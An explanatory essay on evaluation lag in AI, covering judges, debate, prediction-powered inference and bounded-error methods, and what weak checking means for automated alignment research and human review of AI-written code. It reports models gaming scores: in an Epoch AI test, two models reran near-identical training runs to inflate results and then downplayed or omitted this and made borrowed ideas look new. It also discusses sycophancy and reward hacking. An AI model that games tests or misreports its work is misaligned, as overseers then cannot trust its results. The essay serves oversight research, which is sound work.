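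Debate helped a little or not at all on the other tasks, which included mathematics, logic and science. In these tasks, the judge had the same information as the debaters but less skill. A judge that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two technical arguments is sound. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier evidence that debate does no better on reasoning tasks than a majority vote over the same number of answers.

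They also let the models choose which answer to defend, as a model would in real use. In consultancy, the judge accepted the consultant's answer equally often whether it was right or wrong, so its verdicts contained no information about correctness. In debate, the judge rejected right answers slightly more often than in consultancy, and wrong answers much more often.

The next table uses invented numbers to show how much this difference could matter. In both cases, the model chooses the right answer 70% of the time.

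| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right choices accepted | 80% | 75% |
| Wrong choices accepted | 80% | 50% |
| Judging accuracy | 62% | 67.5% |
| Share of accepted choices that are right | 70% | 78% |

In both cases, the judge would be right more often if it trusted the model. But training on the choices accepted after consultancy would repeat the model's errors at their original rate, while debate would filter some of them out.

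Stronger debaters made the judges more accurate, which is what overseers of increasingly capable models would want, though the improvement was modest. The models in this experiment are now old, and none had trained for debate, whereas the theoretical case for debate applies only to debaters that have trained against the judge. The critic in the more recent *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* did train in front of a judge, but it learned slowly from the judge's verdicts.

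Written criticism has worked better in *TCS-BENCH*, where another model's critiques helped to select correct proofs.

### A few human labels

Labeling a small sample of answers can correct a judge's estimate of how often a model is right, though it can't correct the judge's verdicts on the remaining answers. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of a model's 10,000 answers. People check 200 of them and find that 70% are correct, while the judge had accepted 78% of the same 200. The judge overestimated accuracy by 8 percentage points on this sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 answers is 72%. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference.

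Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how many labels such methods can save. If *r* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, then even with unlimited verdicts from the judge,

labels needed with the judge ≥ (1 − *r*²) × labels needed without it

If the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's answers are, *r*² can't exceed one half, so the judge can at most halve the number of labels needed.

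A model that gets 900 of 1,000 answers right shows why. A judge that is also right 90% of the time makes 100 mistakes when judging the 1,000 answers. In the best case, it rejects all 100 wrong answers, but then its 100 mistakes are all rejections of correct answers, so half of its 200 rejections are mistaken. The next table applies the formula to this model and four invented judges, assuming that precise measurement would take 1,000 labels without a judge.

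| Judge | Judging accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90% | 100% | 100% | 1,000 |
| Equally good on right and wrong answers | 90% | 90% | 10% | 610 |
| Rejects every wrong answer | 90% | 89% | 0% | 556 |
| Much more accurate than the model | 98% | 98% | 2% | 191 |

The first three judges are equally accurate, but one saves no labels and another saves 44%. High agreement with human labels therefore doesn't guarantee that a judge will save much work.

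Using a weaker judge without correction can even reverse a ranking. Suppose a judge answers 80% of a set of true-or-false questions correctly, and its answers serve as the key for two better models. Both models get those 80% right. Model A also gets half of the remaining questions right, for a true accuracy of 90%, and model B gets three quarters of them right, for 95%. On those remaining questions, the judge marks right answers wrong and wrong answers right, so it gives A 90% and B 85%.

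In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on MT-Bench, the savings were usually well below half. They exceeded half only when the strongest judges evaluated Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the savings slightly, but not enough to exceed the limit when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge.

The theorem assumes that people label a random sample, that the estimate must be unbiased, and that judging is about as hard as answering. Dorner and colleagues point out that a judge can save more labeling when judging is much easier than answering or when there is plenty of data to train a specialized judge. For example, if the judge makes a fifth as many mistakes as the model, the possible saving rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 10.

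A developer can also reduce the number of human labels needed by asking a narrower question. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) considers whether an updated model is worse than the old one. If the two versions give the same answer to 900 of 1,000 questions, those questions can't affect the comparison, and people need to label only the answers to the other 100. A judge helps choose which of these to label first. A bad judge wastes labels but can't invalidate the statistical guarantee, because the final comparison uses only the human labels.

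### Judges with bounded error

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, drop the requirement that the estimate be unbiased. Their method estimates how often a model fails, for example by writing something unsafe. It uses a small set of human-labeled responses to calculate plausible ranges for the share of failures that the judge flags and the share of acceptable responses that it flags by mistake. If the judge flagged 16 of 20 known failures, the first range would be roughly 67% to 87%.

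The method then finds the failure rate that best fits both the human labels and a much larger set of judge verdicts, while keeping the judge's two rates within their ranges. A small set of labels can lead to implausible estimates of the judge's reliability if those rates are unconstrained. The ranges also make the estimated failure rate vary less from sample to sample, but it will be biased if the judge's true rates lie outside them.

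Llama 3.3 70B judged responses from the older Alpaca 7B on a set of safety tests. The new method's mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true failure rate, was about 9% lower than that of the best existing methods. Grouping the responses by the judge's confidence and fitting each group separately reduced the error by more than 30% when labels were scarcest. Mean squared error is normally inversely proportional to the number of labels, so these improvements are equivalent to having roughly 10% and 43% more labels.

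According to the theory behind the method, uncertainty about the judge's two rates limits the savings. If someone knew those rates exactly, the judge's verdicts could replace human labels almost without limit. For example, the second judge in the table of labels has an *r*² of 0.39. With known rates, 100 human labels and 10,000 of its verdicts would be as informative as about 4,000 human labels.

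But those rates can differ greatly between generators. In the experiment by Zhou, Xu and colleagues, a judge that caught 68% of a weak generator's errors caught only 17% of a stronger one's. If the stronger generator is wrong 20% of the time, and the judge also rejects 5% of its correct answers, the judge will reject 7.4% of the generator's answers overall. Someone who assumed that the judge still catches 68% of errors would conclude that the generator is wrong only about 4% of the time. Developers therefore need new human labels for each model they evaluate, based on that model's own answers.

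### Which method suits which task?

Running code, checking formal proofs and collecting human labels add evidence that doesn't depend on a model's judgment. The other methods are easier to apply to open-ended tasks, but they are still vulnerable to errors the models share.

| Method | What it adds | Main limit | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting many judges (Weaver) | Other models' verdicts, weighted by estimated reliability | Shared errors look like reliability | Choosing among many answers when some are correct |
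| Training a judge | Experience with labeled errors | Loses accuracy on new questions and newer generators | Familiar types of question with a steady supply of known answers |
| Running code | What the program actually does | Someone must know the right output, and tests miss some cases | Programs with a clear specification |
| Proof checkers | Confirmation that every logical step is valid | The formal statement may not mean what the author intended | Mathematics and software that people can describe formally |
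| Debate and critiques | Specific claims and objections to check | The judge may not be able to follow the argument | Questions that turn on a quotation or a single step |
| A few human labels | An estimate of the judge's errors | At most halves the labels needed if the judge is no more accurate than the model | Measuring a model's overall accuracy or failure rate |

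## What would a lasting gap mean for automated research and human oversight?

Formal proofs, programs and short factual answers will probably remain easier to check than research plans or arguments about safety. Developers use evaluation to decide what models learn, so this difference could have effects that build up over years. The argument has four steps:

1. To train a model or choose among its answers, developers need a signal of which answers are good.
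2. Where checking is cheap, they can get a large amount of accurate signal.
3. Where checking is expensive, they have to go by appearances, so training and selection favor answers that look right.
4. Models therefore improve faster at work that is easy to check. In other fields, they produce growing amounts of work that people have less reason to trust.

In a hypothetical example, models produce results in two fields, and half of the results are right at first. Results are easy to check in the first field and hard to check in the second. A judge accepts 95% of right results in both fields, but it also accepts 5% of wrong results in the first and 80% in the second. Several years later, the models produce ten times as many results. The share of right results has risen to 90% in the first field but only to 60% in the second, where the judge now accepts 90% of wrong results because they look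 more convincing.

| | Easy to check, at first | Easy to check, later | Hard to check, at first | Hard to check, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results produced | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Right results accepted | 475 | 8,550 | 475 | 5,700 |
| Wrong results accepted | 25 | 50 | 400 | 3,600 |
| Share of accepted results that are wrong | 5% | 0.6% | 46% | 39% |

A smaller share of the hard field's accepted results is now wrong, but the number of errors that get through has risen from 400 to 3,600. In the easy field, that number has risen from 25 to 50. If people have time to recheck 100 of the hard field's accepted results each year, they cover 11% of them at first and 1% later.

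In the self-training experiment in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, the judge's approval rose while accuracy didn't, which supports the claim that weak checks select for answers that look correct. The claim that easy-to-run checks give a good signal is less secure, because OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular programming benchmark, are broken. Those tasks are easy to score, but the scores are a poor guide to ability.

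### Carlsmith on alignment research

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith wants AI that can safely do alignment research at least as well as the top human experts, because people may be too slow to keep up if AI also speeds up the development of more powerful systems. A model might be capable of such research, and not be scheming against its developers, yet fail to deliver it because the developers can't tell good research from bad. It might appeal to their biases (sycophancy) or cheat on their tests (reward hacking), or they might not know how to assess its work.

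How likely this is depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith calls work "number-go-up" when a precise measure shows whether it succeeded, as in much of the research that makes models more capable. In "normal science", such as biology, people have to interpret results, but they keep correcting their interpretations using experiments and mathematics. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only think and argue. Carlsmith considers the human record of judging such work fairly weak, since experts go on disagreeing. These categories depend on how people can evaluate the work rather than how much original thought went into it, so Einstein's theory of relativity doesn't count as conceptual research, because physicists could test it.

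Alignment research includes all three kinds. Researchers can measure how often a model deceives users and try to reduce the rate, or run experiments to find out why it does. They also have to decide which dangers to look for and write safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Carlsmith worries most about this conceptual part, and the stakes there are also higher. If a flawed idea ruins a training run, the developers can try again, but they may not get a second chance after relying on a flawed safety case.

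In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even if no model is scheming. Bowkis and colleagues point out that developers have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty, because they can't safely test an advanced AI by putting it in a position to cause serious harm. Developers must then judge how much those substitutes reveal about the behavior they care about.

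They expect the resulting errors to be systematic, which would make extra research less reassuring than it seems. If ten studies each have an independent 20% chance of missing a danger, all ten will miss it about once in ten million cases. If they all rest on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being wrong in a way that hides the danger, all ten will miss it 20% of the time.

### Can use and better critics solve the problem?

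Practical use eventually provides a good test of research on making models more capable, since a bad training method produces a worse model. But a LessWrong commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that while people can use revenue, or later the production of chips and electricity, to tell whether AI has become more capable, they have only fallible human judgment to tell whether it is aligned. Use does expose some safety failures, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous advice, but it is a poor test for rare or catastrophic failures because it reveals them only after the harm has happened.

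Another reply is that better models will also be better critics. Carlsmith expects people to use AI to check AI, for instance by having models debate or splitting a hard evaluation into easier parts. The goal is to judge research at the level of top human experts, which should be much easier than judging superhuman research. But this help may have limits. Carlsmith doubts that a large team of average crowdworkers could assess a new result in string theory, however many AI debates they listened to.

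Carlsmith proposes automating experimental alignment research first, because people can evaluate it fairly well, and then using it to improve ways of checking conceptual work. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. They could also keep recent scientific results out of a model's training data and test whether non-specialists can use the model to reach the same conclusions. These tests need known answers, so the methods would still have to work on questions whose answers nobody knows.

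Commercial incentives should help too. Companies need good evaluation to automate product design, business strategy or medicine, so they will invest in it whether or not they care about alignment. Models may also learn general skills on checkable tasks and apply them elsewhere, which weakens the argument's first step. Carlsmith worries that companies might automate AI development long before they solve evaluation in other sciences, and that general skills might transfer well enough only in models powerful enough to be dangerous.

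### What research agents did in 2026

The best results so far come from safety research with a measurable score. Anthropic reported in 2026 that AI agents had found ways to reduce alignment failures such as deception. The score measured how much of the distance to perfect performance a method covered, and the agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers. That method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and in a separate behavioral test. So some safety research can benefit from checks that take little effort, and the argument's prediction of slow progress applies to only part of the field.

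A measurable score doesn't guarantee honest results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU hours to invent a training method. Their target was the improvement from a method that people had recently published and the models had never seen. Sol achieved 35% of that improvement on a generous count, but only 15% after Epoch AI allowed for its slower training and excluded gains outside the task's scope. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

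Both models nevertheless reported progress. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. If a method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method is useless. Both models recognized in their reasoning that the reruns would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 noted that it was doing them only in the hope of a luckier result. Its write-up gave them no more than a brief mention, while Sol's didn't mention them at all. The write-ups also made borrowed ideas look new.

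This counts against the assumption that easy checking keeps the signal good. The score was easy to read, but people had to examine how the models had obtained it. They caught the problem, so the research did not escape human oversight, but it took more of their time than you would expect from its scores.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research with no target score. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when data in tables differ from what a model expects. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and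 1 out of 6.

The agents did all the engineering themselves and started with hypotheses much like the authors' own. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas after small tests on unsuitable data. After a few signals failed, one agent concluded that no signal inside the model would work, which the reviewer called a "huge leap".

Poor evaluation doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. AI reviewers raised many of the experts' objections, and the agents' own review tool didn't recommend acceptance in any of 15 rounds. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of changing the research. But the reviews were hard to act on because they listed the most serious faults among many minor ones.

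Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the models may be better at reviewing research than at doing it, which is the opposite of evaluation lag, but they acknowledge that they can't tell whether the reviewers recognized quality. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right every time. A proper test would also need good papers.

The agents also showed no significant sign of hiding or misrepresenting their results, and they gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Selection for appearances would lead us to expect otherwise. The results may differ from those of Epoch AI's test because a model trying to raise a score has an obvious way to cheat, but one experiment of each kind can't establish that.

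Both studies are small. The reviewers in the second knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions their own way. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. Newer models haven't clearly solved the broader problem. In November 2026, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reported that none of six models, including those two, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on Epoch's own work tasks.

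### Twice the code, no more reverts

Software provides evidence on the other side. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that set out to double output with AI. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests (proposed code changes) a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The paper attributes a roughly 1.5-fold increase to the developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once, and its cause is unclear.

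The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. It should have risen if the extra code only looked right, because developers would have had to undo more of it. He et al. reasonably take the fall as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

Reverts are an imperfect measure, because developers have to notice a fault before they can undo it. Suppose 4% of changes are faulty and developers catch and revert half of those, or 2% of all changes. If the faulty share later rises to 6% but developers catch only a third, they still revert 2% of all changes, while the share with uncaught faults has doubled from 2% to 4%.

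The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%. Because the total number of pull requests also rose to 3.1 times its starting level, the number with no human review grew about ninefold.

Developers may also repair a fault with a new change instead of reversing the old one. At the level of AI use reached in April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues couldn't tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones. Developers weren't noticeably more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, but this check is coarse because it doesn't show which files they changed. None of the measures detects code that works today but will be hard to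 maintain.

Review is also light outside this company. In the open-source projects covered by *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no outside review or comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those with such a trace. The difference disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few highly active people may account for it. But reviewers came to write fewer comments per line on both kinds of code, so they were paying less attention even where formal review continued.

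### Does ease of checking explain which tasks succeed?

If ease of checking largely determines what AI can do, agents should do best at the tasks that are easiest to check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well agents perform on OpenAI's own research work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate without human help was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

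Ease of checking doesn't explain this difference well. Developers can test whether such code gives the right output and how fast it runs, although tests may miss problems that appear only under heavy use. Monitoring is mostly a judging task, because the agent reads measurements and decides whether something has gone wrong. Monitoring may be easier than writing complex code. And if most runs go well, an agent that always reports no problem would be right most of the time.

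The argument is mainly about how fast models improve, not how good they are at a given moment, because a task can be easy to check and still very hard to do. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), a companion essay by two researchers from the study by Kirgis and colleagues, notes that AI has made rapid progress in making existing systems more efficient, where success is easy to measure. A fair test would follow many types of task over time and compare how fast success rises on easy-to-check tasks and hard-to-check ones. OpenAI's estimates rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for those taking four to eight hours. But these estimates group tasks by length, not by how easy they are to check.

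The success rates also depend on whether someone can recognize success. The Rundown AI, a newsletter, points out that the charts in OpenAI's earlier report, from September, left out uncertain outcomes. Suppose 100 tasks end in 40 clear successes, 20 clear failures and 40 uncertain results. Leaving out the uncertain ones gives a success rate of 67%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 80%. Hard-to-check tasks probably have more uncertain outcomes, so their success rates are the least reliable.

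### Model lag and human lag

Evaluation lag concerns a single model, but human oversight depends on how well people, with whatever help they have, can check what models produce. People can keep up even if a model's judging lags, and they can fall behind even if it judges its own work perfectly.

| | People can check the work | People can't check the work |
|---|---|---|
| Model judges well | People can confirm that its verdicts are reliable and then use it to save time | Its verdicts are right, but people have only indirect reasons to trust them |
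| Model judges badly | People can catch the errors, at a cost in time | Errors can go unnoticed |

Human reviewers can fall behind because they lack time or because they lack ability. The software company mainly lacked time. Its developers could presumably understand most of the code, but pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Better AI judges can help directly with a shortage of time, because people can check a sample of the verdicts to learn how far to trust the rest.

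The pressure to skip human checks will grow as production gets faster. Suppose that producing a result takes 80% of a project's time and checking it takes 20%. If AI makes production 100 times faster and checking takes as long as before, the project becomes only 4.8 times faster, and checking takes about 96% of the remaining time. Managers who want more speed will then have to improve the checks, hand them to AI or skip some.

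A gap is harder to fix when people lack the ability to judge the work, because they can't label a sample of it correctly either. They then need what Carlsmith calls process-focused evaluation, which uses evidence about how a result was produced, such as its author's record on similar tasks or signs of what a model was trying to do. Researchers could also train a model on easy problems and test it on harder ones that they can still check. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on problems slightly too hard for them to check.

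But this evidence may not hold for problems that people can't check. In the experiment by Zhou, Xu and colleagues, a judge did well on a weaker generator's errors but missed most of a stronger one's, and the earlier results would not have revealed the drop. Self-reference doesn't help either, because a person who can't judge the candidate answer usually can't judge the model's reference answer.
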